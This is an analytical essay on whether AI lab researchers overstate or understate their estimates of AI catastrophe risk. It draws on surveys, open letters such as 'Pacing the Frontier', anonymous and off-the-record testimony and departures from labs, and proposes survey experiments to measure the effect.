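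Carlsmith's readers in the safety community would probably have welcomed such a frank admission. But he had written about AI risk for years before he joined Anthropic, and he counted this as an advantage because he thought working at a company might distort his views. He described people as "quite epistemically permeable", meaning that they readily absorb the beliefs of those around them. He also expected informal social pressure on what he wrote. He did not say that this pressure would make him sound more worried, and since he considered himself substantially more worried about misaligned AI than was typical at Anthropic, his new colleagues might well push him to sound less worried.

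### A survey of safety leaders

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who allowed their answers to be published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

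These figures are much higher than the medians of 5% and 10% that AI Impacts found among published AI researchers, but the two surveys asked different questions. The summit question did not name AI as the cause. One respondent expected most of the risk to come from the effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Another put extinction below 10% but considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility. The difference in questions must explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

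The main objection was to the choice of respondents. A critic familiar with the community argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by admired members of the same group, and then presented their answers as agreement among the field's leaders. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The organiser lacked full data on this and accepted that the effect was real, but thought it was smaller than the critic had suggested.

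The criticism of the reading list applies more to the attendees' priorities than to their estimates of risk. The critic's example was the attendees' wish for more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, which several popular memos had recommended. Selection is the more serious problem for the 25% median, because people who consider extinction very unlikely seldom build careers around preventing it. Inviting more academic machine learning researchers would probably have lowered the median. But the summit may also have had too few people from MIRI and the campaign to pause AI, who tend to be more worried than other safety researchers, and inviting more of them would probably have raised it.

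Even a perfectly representative survey of safety leaders could not show why their estimates were high. Suppose, to simplify, that everyone at a meeting says 25%. At least three different histories could lead to that answer:

| What happened | Estimate before joining the community | Private estimate now | Stated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The community attracted people who were already worried | 25% | 25% | 25% |
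| Its arguments persuaded them | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| They conform to its expectations | 5% | 5% | 25% |

Of these histories, only conformity involves overstatement. The survey measured only the last column, so to tell the histories apart, researchers would have to question the same people before they joined the community and again some years later, once anonymously and once by name. The summit results did not link estimates to names, so respondents had little to gain by exaggerating unless they thought the organisers could identify them. The answers also varied widely, which suggests that the community does not enforce one acceptable number, though everyone could still have raised their estimates from different starting points.

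If members do feel pressure to give an answer near the community's median, those with lower estimates would overstate the risk and those with higher estimates would understate it. In the small model of opposed audiences, the safety audience expects 25% and has a weight of 0.5. A researcher who believes the risk is 5% would tell that audience 11.7%, while one who believes it is 90% would say 68.3%.

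### How much exaggeration is there?

There is little direct testimony of exaggeration. No lab researcher in these exchanges admits to giving safety colleagues a higher p(doom) than they believed, or says a colleague asked them to. The closest accusations are about timelines, meaning forecasts of when human-level or more powerful AI will arrive. A short timeline can make the danger seem more urgent without changing anyone's p(doom).

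The forecast *AI 2027* attracted this suspicion because its title suggested an imminent crisis. A reader wondered whether its makers had really expected AI to advance so fast or had chosen the date to frighten people. One of the makers replied that the belief was sincere, and that they had since moved the forecast back by about a year and now gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028. Someone exaggerating to please alarmed colleagues would be less likely to announce a later date. Another participant agreed that forecasts of very short timelines get a disproportionate share of attention, but that would happen even if every forecaster were sincere, because surprising predictions spread further.

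An earlier dispute was about whether people who predicted imminent AI were running a "scam". A defender objected that honest but unconsciously biased reasoning is not a scam, and said that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for non-profits. The second point is a reasonable answer to the charge that they wanted to sell AI, but it does not rule out a wish to please others in the safety community, which may be stronger at a safety non-profit than at a company.

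Some people suspect that social pressure makes forecasters sound less worried. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built a well-known forecasting model that pointed to the 2050s, and later published several changes that made the forecast earlier. One reader suggested that someone could have adjusted the original model to reach a date as late as the 2050s, which would have sounded more respectable at the time. The reader conceded that there was no proof of social motives, and that the idea was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify". Claims that the community pushes its forecasters towards alarm are equally difficult to falsify.

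Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, vouches for the sincerity of former colleagues who sound alarmed. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that many of them were terrified by the risks of what they were building. He added that his former manager, Evan Hubinger, meant what he said about the chance of extinction and had worked on the problem since long before language models made money. Benton is not a neutral witness, because he shares his colleagues' worries and was about to join METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. But he had worked closely with Hubinger and heard more from him than his public statements.

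### Pressure to sound moderate

The safety community also gives its members reasons to say less. It values calibration, or giving probabilities that match how often predictions come true. Someone who repeatedly predicts disasters that don't happen loses credibility. One critic thought the title *AI 2027* would damage the field's reputation when 2027 came, and that its makers were gaining attention at the expense of more cooperative colleagues. Another feared that talk of short timelines would encourage investors who didn't care about extinction to put more money into the AI race.

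Soares thinks arguments within the community can make very worried people sound less worried. He describes people who lean towards a 90% risk but answer hesitantly because they don't want to seem overconfident to colleagues who say 25%. He thinks an official who hears only their uncertainty misses that both groups consider the race to build superintelligence reckless. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, doubted that this happens much. He thought people were more likely to hedge because they feared an outside audience would find their position unpalatable, and that having many safety researchers work at AI companies was a much bigger problem for clear communication.

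A disagreement about policy can also look like timidity. One participant in the discussion would not simply tell officials to stop the race, because someone who puts the risk at 25% can imagine many ways a badly designed halt would make things worse. The participant compared calling for a halt to Iranians confidently demanding an end to the Shah's rule without knowing what would replace it. A researcher with this view could give the 25% estimate without softening it and still sound less alarmed than an activist who shares it.

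People who work on policy have often advised moderation. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required leading AI companies to report on safety. Soares had urged its drafters to talk explicitly about extinction and to demand stronger rules. A friend who helped write the bill concluded from the veto that even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares instead thought the bill's modest demands made the danger seem unreal, since few people would respond to a threat to everyone's life by requiring an annual report. Shlegeris believed that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack. The veto is consistent with all these views, as Soares acknowledged, but the dispute shows that some people who feared AI recommended mentioning extinction less.

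Members of the safety community also sometimes correct exaggeration. When Soares wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the issue thought the danger was really small, other participants pointed out informed sceptics who put it at about 1%, and one called his claim wrong. *AI 2027* describes in detail how AI might kill almost everyone, but another reader noticed that its forecasters often used mild phrases in interviews, such as AI "taking over". If the safety community strongly rewarded dramatic language, its best-known forecasters would be especially unlikely to soften theirs.

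On the available evidence, safety and effective-altruist circles encourage worried people to speak and sometimes criticise those who sound calm, but nothing shows that they regularly lead lab researchers to sound more worried than they are. This may be because overstatement is harder to detect than understatement. Former employees sometimes say that they held back, but few people would want to admit exaggerating the risk of human extinction to impress their friends.

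### Anthropic's distance from effective altruism

Ties to effective altruism became a liability after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors and an early investor in Anthropic, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Political opponents of AI regulation then accused people who warned about AI of being effective altruists.

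In March 2025 Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism. She said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the terminology and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee who works on Claude's character, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that it was "not a theme of the organization". Together the statements gave a misleading impression, though neither was necessarily false. Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding page had said that both were excited about effective altruism. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign a pledge, popular in the movement, to give away part of his income. The chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that can exercise significant control over Anthropic.

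Effective altruists were among the sharpest critics of these answers. One wrote that being evasive about easily checked facts made Anthropic harder to trust when the stakes were higher. Others thought the evasiveness only helped opponents who wanted to make the movement look sinister. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist agreed that the quotations were misleading on their own, but sympathised with anyone facing a journalist who might want damaging remarks. Daniela Amodei later gave a more careful answer, comparing herself to someone who shares some of a political ideology's ideas without belonging to a party.

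Her statements in Wired understated the company's ties to a movement, which is different from understating the risk. Dario Amodei went on warning about AI throughout 2025. Playing down the connection could help a lab leader keep talking about catastrophe, because opponents would find it harder to dismiss the warning as a sect's doctrine. It can also backfire, because listeners who discover the connection may wonder what else the speaker has left out.

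Hostile writers still distrust Anthropic for its association with effective altruism. Orlowski (2026), in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, accused the company of following a misanthropic agenda from effective altruism. When Anthropic went public in November, Shultz (2026) complained in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that many of its newly rich employees were effective altruists, were at least curious about the movement, or were "hiding in plain sight", a charge that employees can hardly disprove by denying that they belong to it.

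Attacks can be more personal when a researcher gives a warning. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Bass (2026) claimed that a network of safety groups and journalists depended on the rising value of Anthropic's shares and amplified fear of AI in return. He presented Coxon as a product of that network. Financial ties between a company and the groups that assess it deserve scrutiny, but they can't show whether Coxon believed what he said. Critics have made an argument similar to Bass's about effective-altruist funding for a survey of AI researchers.

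The same connection can therefore raise a researcher's reputation with some audiences and damage it with others. Someone who has spent years at safety conferences may seem thoughtful and well informed to other attendees, who know the arguments and perhaps the speaker. A hostile reader takes those years as a sign that the speaker has adopted a creed. A researcher who wants to persuade both audiences might keep the same risk estimate but avoid the community's vocabulary and events. However, people who have benefited from the movement may resent a former member who will not admit to having belonged.

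### Objections to the word "doomer"

Some worried researchers have considered reclaiming the insult "doomer". An argument against this, even if the word became harmless, circulated in the safety community. It draws on an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who wrote that people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity. Researchers who call themselves doomers are describing who they are, so they may feel disloyal if they change their minds. Saying "Given the evidence I have, I think catastrophe is likely" instead states a conclusion that new evidence could change.

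The label also groups together people who disagree. The critic had assumed it meant someone with a p(doom) of about 80% or more, but guests at a party gave several other definitions. Very few of the 59 summit respondents would meet an 80% threshold, since only nine gave an estimate of 70% or higher. If the label covered everyone who thinks the danger is worth worrying about, it would include many published AI researchers. The critic preferred to state the belief directly, as in "people who put the risk above 80%", or to use "AI pessimist" when a short name was necessary. The critic thought the extra effort of a longer description might be an advantage, because it makes people talk less about one another and more about the evidence.

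Adopting the label could also make it harder for a lab researcher to revise an estimate. Someone known as a doomer who goes from 40% to 10% after seeing better safety results may lose friends, invitations and a reputation for seriousness. To avoid that, they might keep saying 40%, overstating a concern they once held sincerely. A researcher known as an optimist would have the opposite problem if they became more worried. Either could make a later change easier by saying from the start what evidence would change their estimate.

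## Do researchers speak differently when their names are withheld or they have left?

Researchers who answer anonymously have little reputation at stake, and those who have left a lab no longer have to consider their employer. If outside audiences distort what lab staff say about catastrophic risk, both groups should speak differently from colleagues who give their names and still work at a lab. But researchers choose whether to stay anonymous or resign, and those who do may have held different views all along.

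### The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and a few smaller companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing that progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) they don't want a pause.

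The public list showed each signatory either by name, often with a job title, or as "Anonymous" with only the employer. Signatories could also add a comment. The organisers had some control over how people appeared. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an OpenAI employee known online as Roon signed with a real name, but the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler. Neither Nolan nor The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026) names the organisers.

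Many signatories had little reason to fear their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

A copy of the list made on the day of publication, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), contains 1,134 signatures, of which 267 (24%) are anonymous. The copy gives a total for each of the four largest employers but does not break down the anonymous signatures. A line-by-line count of them produces these shares:

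| Employer | Signatures | Anonymous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |

A gap as wide as the one between Google and OpenAI would almost never arise by chance if their staff had been equally willing to give their names. Google employees also seem to have signed less often. Mowshowitz reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures that evening by staff numbers from LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some of Google's signatories worked in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business.

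Google's low turnout and high anonymity would both make sense if its staff felt less free to speak, and The Next Web mentions official endorsements only from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Meta's numbers don't fit that explanation. The Next Web reported that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Yet Meta's signatories were about as willing to give their names as OpenAI's. Perhaps Meta's more cautious employees did not sign at all.

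The share of signatures that are anonymous can mislead for that reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people at each of two companies agree with a letter. At the first, 20 sign by name, 5 sign anonymously and 75 stay silent out of fear. At the second, 60 sign by name and 40 sign anonymously. The anonymous share is 20% at the first company and 40% at the second, even though fear silenced 75 people at the first and none at the second.

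The list also gives no reasons for anonymity. Some signatories may have worried about their managers, or about a government that had restricted the release of their companies' models that summer. Others may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers or keep their names off a searchable page. Only some of these motives involve what outsiders think of the researcher.

One named signatory, Vie McCoy of OpenAI, did address such an audience directly, writing that the decision would not "sit right with everyone, particularly my accelerationist followers". McCoy assured them of continued support for ending death and disease and continued opposition to a permanent pause. McCoy took a position that these followers disliked, then explained it in terms they might accept. This is good evidence that McCoy wrote with accelerationists in mind, but not that McCoy misstated any belief.

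### How much a signature reveals

The signatories gave no probability of catastrophe and did not use the word "extinction". The think tank IFP found three claims in the letter: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, automation would pose serious risks, and having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks. Someone could accept all three whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%.

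Mowshowitz thinks the wording was mild on purpose, because each stronger sentence would have lost signatures. Nate Soares, who had urged people to speak about the danger without embarrassment, called the letter "softpedaling". He objected especially to its opening claim that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or more than 90%, and that engineers who disagreed in that way about a bridge would close it immediately.

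A joint letter can therefore understate the concern of its most worried signatories without any of them lying, and overstate the concern of the least worried, who might sign because their colleagues have. The 70 public comments are more revealing, since people chose their own words. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, said that building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it is "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta considered good outcomes the most likely but thought the risk of catastrophe high enough to take seriously.

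Several signatories added comments under their own names that went beyond the text. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophic or existential risks much more likely. Although Google had the highest share of anonymous signatories, this direct criticism shows that not everyone there was afraid to be identified. However, only 6% of signatories commented, and people who write comments for publication are presumably among the least afraid.

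### Anonymity when staff oppose the powerful

Anonymity was more common on an earlier letter that criticised AI companies, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), published in June 2024. Six of its 13 signatories (46%) withheld their names. The signatories, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI, and asked companies not to punish staff who voiced such concerns.

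Four of the five current employees signed anonymously, all but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, compared with two of the eight former employees. This pattern fits fear of an employer, but the numbers are tiny. If anonymity were unrelated to whether signatories still worked at a lab, current employees would still account for at least four of the six anonymous signatures about 9% of the time.

The signatories said that some of them reasonably feared retaliation. All six anonymous signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and Quartz reported that OpenAI staff who refused to sign strict confidentiality agreements lost their equity. An employee in that position had a financial reason to stay anonymous, even if journalists and machine learning researchers would have approved of them speaking out.

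Anonymous signatures were also common on a letter that did not concern extinction. In February 2026, more than 450 employees of Google and OpenAI, almost 400 of them at Google, urged their companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. About half of the signatories withheld their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* (2026).

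These three letters suggest that staff hide their names more often when they oppose an employer or a government than when they voice concern about AI itself. A stigma on talk of extinction would have produced more anonymity on "Pacing the Frontier" than on the military letter. However, the July signatories avoided the word "extinction", perhaps because of the stigma. Timing also matters, because talk of catastrophe became more respectable between 2024 and 2026. Three named signatories of the 2024 letter, Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, also signed the 2026 one by name. The four anonymous OpenAI employees would make a better comparison, but outsiders cannot trace them.

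### What researchers say off the record

The writer Jasmine Sun has conducted hour-long, off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier labs, including friends, acquaintances and strangers. She described these interviews on a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. Zershaaneh Qureshi hosted the episode, which was recorded on 4 June 2026.

Sun said it was "not an uncommon belief" among lab researchers that AI had something like a 10% chance of "killing everybody." She did not say how many people she had interviewed or how many of them believed this, so her account can't be used to calculate an average. It also doesn't show more alarm than researchers express publicly, since Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic have given figures at least that high under their own names. If researchers were heavily understating the risk in public, one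 might expect Sun to hear much higher numbers in private.

Some of the people Sun heard from showed less concern for humanity than researchers usually express in public. One man at a conference workshop told her that everyone there worried about what would happen to humans, but that his own worry was "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", by which he meant people. Another influential figure was more interested in what AI systems would do with one another in 1,000 years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun does not think such views are common in the labs. But anyone who holds them would have good reason to hide them in public, and might voice more concern about losing control of AI than they feel.

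Sun also suggested that an executive who cares little about safety might pretend to care to recruit researchers who do. She thought Altman's statements on safety arguably had "this flavor". He would then be overstating his concern to an audience that includes potential employees, but this is her interpretation of his motives, and she did not report anyone admitting to it. She thought the stigma of the word "doomer" was strongest among venture capitalists and start-ups, and weaker inside the labs, where many people share the fear.

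Confidentiality protects researchers from the public's judgment, but it doesn't stop them caring what the interviewer thinks. Sun told Qureshi that she probably wouldn't build a technology that she thought had a 10% chance of killing everyone, and she asks researchers whether their work feels dissonant. A friend answering her might emphasise their doubts to seem thoughtful, or mention a lower risk to make the job easier to defend. Qureshi wondered whether the most nihilistic remarks were posturing or edgy humour. Sun accepted that people exaggerate, but thought that jokes can let people say things they feel unable to say seriously.

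The consultancy Gladstone AI collected an earlier set of private statements for *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report that the US State Department commissioned. Gladstone spoke with more than 200 people, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Egan (2024) reports in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that Gladstone asked experts at frontier labs for the chance that an AI incident would lead to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%.

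Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, later said that the team had asked only "5-10" people for those estimates, according to *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (Krietzberg, 2024). He added that those working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers in every case. The report called the estimates informal and likely subject to significant bias.

The poll question was also unclear. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, pointed out that catastrophic and existential outcomes are very different, and that 4% to 20% would make no sense as the chance of an existential disaster in a single year. Gladstone's own summary described the figures as the chance of ending up on a path to catastrophe during 2024, which could happen without anyone noticing that year. The figures are therefore not comparable to a named researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction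 this century.

The interviewees' complaints are more informative than their probabilities. In TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (2024), one person described a lab's approach to safety as lax, and another doubted that their lab could contain an AI system with human-level abilities. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said that many lab staff who raised concerns expected to lose their influence over future decisions if they spoke publicly. This gave them a reason to keep quiet that had more to do with power inside the company than with reputation.

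Gladstone was not a neutral listener. It had a government contract to study AI dangers, and Jeremie Harris described the project as a "clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. Such a project attracts worried people and gives them a reason to stress their concerns. Krietzberg reported that the report's co-author Mark Beall left on the day it came out to start a political action committee for AI safety. The complaints may still be true, but researchers who thought the danger small had less to gain from talking to Gladstone.

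### People who left

Geoffrey Hinton is the most famous example of a researcher who spoke more freely after leaving a lab. In March 2023, while still at Google, he told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, and would not go further. He resigned that spring, aged 75, and said he wanted to talk about the dangers without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly. Later that year he warned that AI was a "more urgent" threat than climate change, according to the New York Post (2024). Egan reported that by March 2024 he had put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10%.

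Hinton's own explanation supports the idea that his job had held him back. But he was worried about the effect on Google, not about ridicule from other researchers, so his case provides little evidence about the effect of outside reputation. Some of the increase in his public concern would probably have happened even if he had stayed. He was already alarmed before he left, and a 10% risk is consistent with "not inconceivable". The technology was also changing, which alarmed Yoshua Bengio in the same year although he had no company to leave.

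The departures of February 2026 fit less well with the idea that researchers speak more freely after leaving. Mrinank Sharma was free to be blunt when he left Anthropic, but he wrote about poetry in the letter that PC Gamer mocked. An OpenAI researcher left the same week, citing ethical concerns. But the plainest statement about existential danger in Axios' account of that week came from Hieu Pham, who was still at OpenAI.

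Other former employees have been far more specific. The New York Post reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, after he left OpenAI in 2024, put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. This would show that leaving changed what he said only if he had given a lower figure while he worked there. According to Quartz, he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of human-level AI. Saunders gave a similar reason in testimony to the US Senate in September 2024. He thought that OpenAI would not make responsible decisions by itself, and that the public and scientists had to be involved in decisions about technology that put everyone at risk (Saunders, 2024). Both men left because they were already worried. A comparison would therefore find more alarm among people who left than among people who stayed, even if everyone had always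 spoken honestly.

Leaving also gives researchers new people to please. Someone who joins a safety non-profit needs its staff, donors and supporters to take them seriously, and journalists are more likely to call a former employee whose story is frightening than one whose story is reassuring. A researcher who gave up a large salary may also want to believe that the danger justified leaving. These pressures can all raise the risk estimate a researcher states, just when leaving the employer would let them speak more honestly. If a researcher's estimate rises from 10% to 25% after they resign, they may have understated the risk before, be overstating it now, or have changed their mind.

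Some people who leave labs later return to one. Saunders was working at Anthropic by July 2026 and signed "Pacing the Frontier" as its employee. Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI years earlier, joined its board in September 2026. At that time he wrote that he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it without better alignment, in which case "most people could die", according to Axios. He still sounded alarmed while taking an official position at a lab, but he gave a conditional warning rather than a new probability, so it is unclear whether he had softened his 2023 estimates. Anyone else who has left and hopes to work at a lab again also has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

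A better before-and-after comparison would follow three groups: people who moved to safety organisations, people who moved to unrelated jobs, and people who stayed. Suppose all three publicly put the risk at 10% in January. By December, those who stayed say 15%, those in unrelated jobs say 18%, and those at safety organisations say 25%. The five-point rise among those who stayed would suggest that events had made everyone more worried. The extra three points among people in unrelated jobs might come from no longer working for the lab, and the further seven among people at safety organisations might come from having a new audience. But the people who chose safety work might also have reacted more strongly to the same events.

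### Two experiments

None of the letters or interviews assigned anonymity at random, so the people who hid their names differed from those who didn't. A list experiment avoids this problem by letting people admit a sensitive belief without revealing it to anyone, including the investigators. Investigators divide respondents at random into two groups. The first sees four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work" and "I learned to program before I was 12", and the second sees the same four plus a fifth: "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century." Each respondent reports only how many of the statements are true, not which ones.

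Suppose the first group reports an average of 1.9 true statements and the second an average of 2.3. Because the lists were assigned at random, the two groups should agree about equally with the harmless statements, so the difference of 0.4 must come from the fifth statement. This means about 40% of respondents hold the sensitive belief. Researchers are understating their concern if only 25% say they hold it when the investigators ask them directly and publish their names, and overstating it if 55% do.

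The method works only if the extra statement doesn't change how people count the others. It also doesn't protect anyone for whom all five statements are true, because an answer of five reveals the belief. Investigators therefore choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of the same person. The method's greatest weakness is imprecision. With 200 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. The true share could then be anywhere from 20% to 60%, a range that includes the 25% who admitted the belief by name. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 3,000 people in each group, more than the 1,134 who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day.

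An experiment that randomly assigned lab researchers to answer by name or anonymously would need fewer people. Investigators could tell half the researchers that their answers would appear with their names and the other half that nobody could identify them, then ask everyone for a probability of extinction by a fixed date. If individual answers typically differed from the average by about 20 percentage points, about 350 researchers would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of six points between the groups. The investigators would have to keep both promises and collect so little personal information that a member of a small team could trust the promise of anonymity.

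Refusals could bias a comparison of named and anonymous answers. If the most worried researchers declined to answer once they learned that their names would appear, the average level of concern in the named group would fall even though nobody had changed an answer. Investigators should therefore recruit everyone before telling them whether they will be named, and report how many people in each group then drop out. A higher dropout rate in the named group would be evidence of pressure to stay silent.

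If researchers answered differently when named than when anonymous, that would not show which audience had influenced them. To find out, the investigators could divide the named group and tell each part truthfully who would see its answers: the employer, the organisers of a machine learning conference, or a safety organisation that offers grants. If risk estimates fell only when the employer would read them, that would suggest researchers were responding to the company rather than to concerns about outside reputation. If estimates fell for the conference and rose for the safety organisation, researchers would be adjusting their answers to what each audience wanted to hear.

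## Do researchers misjudge how many colleagues share their concern?

A lab researcher may keep quiet about catastrophic risk because they misjudge what their colleagues think, even when hardly anyone would hold speaking up against them. One such misjudgment is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people hold a view but each believes that few others do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of the 100 people in a research group privately worry about extinction. Each of the 60 would say so if they thought at least 40 colleagues agreed, but each guesses that only 20 do, so all of them stay silent. They hear no concern and conclude that they guessed right. Perhaps only three people in the group would think less of a worried colleague, but the 60 can't find this out while they all stay silent.

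The citizens Kuran described had good reason to fear a government that punished its opponents. The fear in the research group should be easier to remove because it rests on a mistake. There is no hostile majority to win over, so the 60 concerned researchers only need to learn that they share the same concern.

The same mistake can distort the risk estimates people give. In the small model of opposed audiences, the researcher lowered a private estimate of 10% because machine learning colleagues expected to hear 1%. If those colleagues actually believe 10%, the researcher has understated the risk to please people who would have preferred to hear 10%.

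### What language researchers guessed in 2022

To detect pluralistic ignorance, investigators have to ask people both what they think and what they expect others to think. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked both in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. One of their concerns was that early-career researchers might avoid an important topic because they believed the field did not value it and reviewers would reject work on it.

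The survey ran in May and June 2022. Its results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Of these, 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry. They anonymously said whether they agreed with each statement, then guessed what percentage of researchers like themselves would agree, choosing from ranges 20 percentage points wide. The average guesses below come from the conference version (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, but the organisers let respondents use their own definitions.

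| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Existing methods, scaled up, could solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

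On average, these researchers judged their colleagues' concern about catastrophe almost perfectly. The method could detect errors, since respondents greatly overestimated how many colleagues had faith in scaling and underestimated by 16 points how many expected AI to transform society. If researchers feared looking gullible about AI's power, more colleagues agreed with them than the average respondent thought.

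The average guess can be accurate even when individual guesses are poor, though. If 55% of respondents had chosen the 0–20% range and the rest 60–80%, the average would still be 37%, counting each range at its midpoint, but every guess would be wrong. Any worried researcher in the larger group would have thought that few colleagues shared the concern. The actual guesses across the whole survey missed by about 19 to 21 points on average, and respondents who called themselves completely confident did slightly worse than the others. A better test would look separately at the guesses of people who thought a catastrophe plausible, because only they can wrongly believe that they are alone in their concern.

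The word "plausible" is also ambiguous. A commenter on *Survey of NLP Researchers*, an online summary by one of the organisers, noted that one person might take it to mean a chance of at least 1% and another merely "not completely impossible". Respondents also had different catastrophes in mind, including an AI system that malfunctions in unfamiliar conditions and sets off a weapons launch. Some objected that nuclear war was too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder statement, so Michael and colleagues think the 36% figure understates serious concern.

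Self-selection could have had the opposite effect. Respondents guessed the views of the whole field, but the organisers could compare those guesses only with participants' answers, and many participants had heard about the survey on Twitter. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the true share across the field was below 36% and the average guess was too high.

The survey closed five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and only about 72 respondents worked in industry, which includes many companies that have never trained a frontier model. The survey gives no sign that NLP researchers as a group underestimated concern about catastrophe in 2022, but we can't infer from it how concerned staff at OpenAI or Anthropic think their colleagues are in 2026.

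Outsiders may have misjudged the field more than its members did. Another commenter on the summary had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or consider it potentially catastrophic. Someone in AI safety who underestimates other researchers' concern may expect ridicule they won't face.

### Answers without names

AI Impacts, whose different wordings of the extinction question produced different answers, ran the best-known surveys of AI researchers. It surveyed 738 authors from two leading machine learning conferences in 2022 and 2,778 authors from six publication venues in 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts promised respondents anonymity in everything it published. Colleagues and employers therefore could not see who had given a high estimate, though the organisers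 might have been able to, because they had invited each author individually.

The medians in 2022 were 5% or 10%, the same as in 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. In 2023, 68% thought that machines able to outperform humans at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

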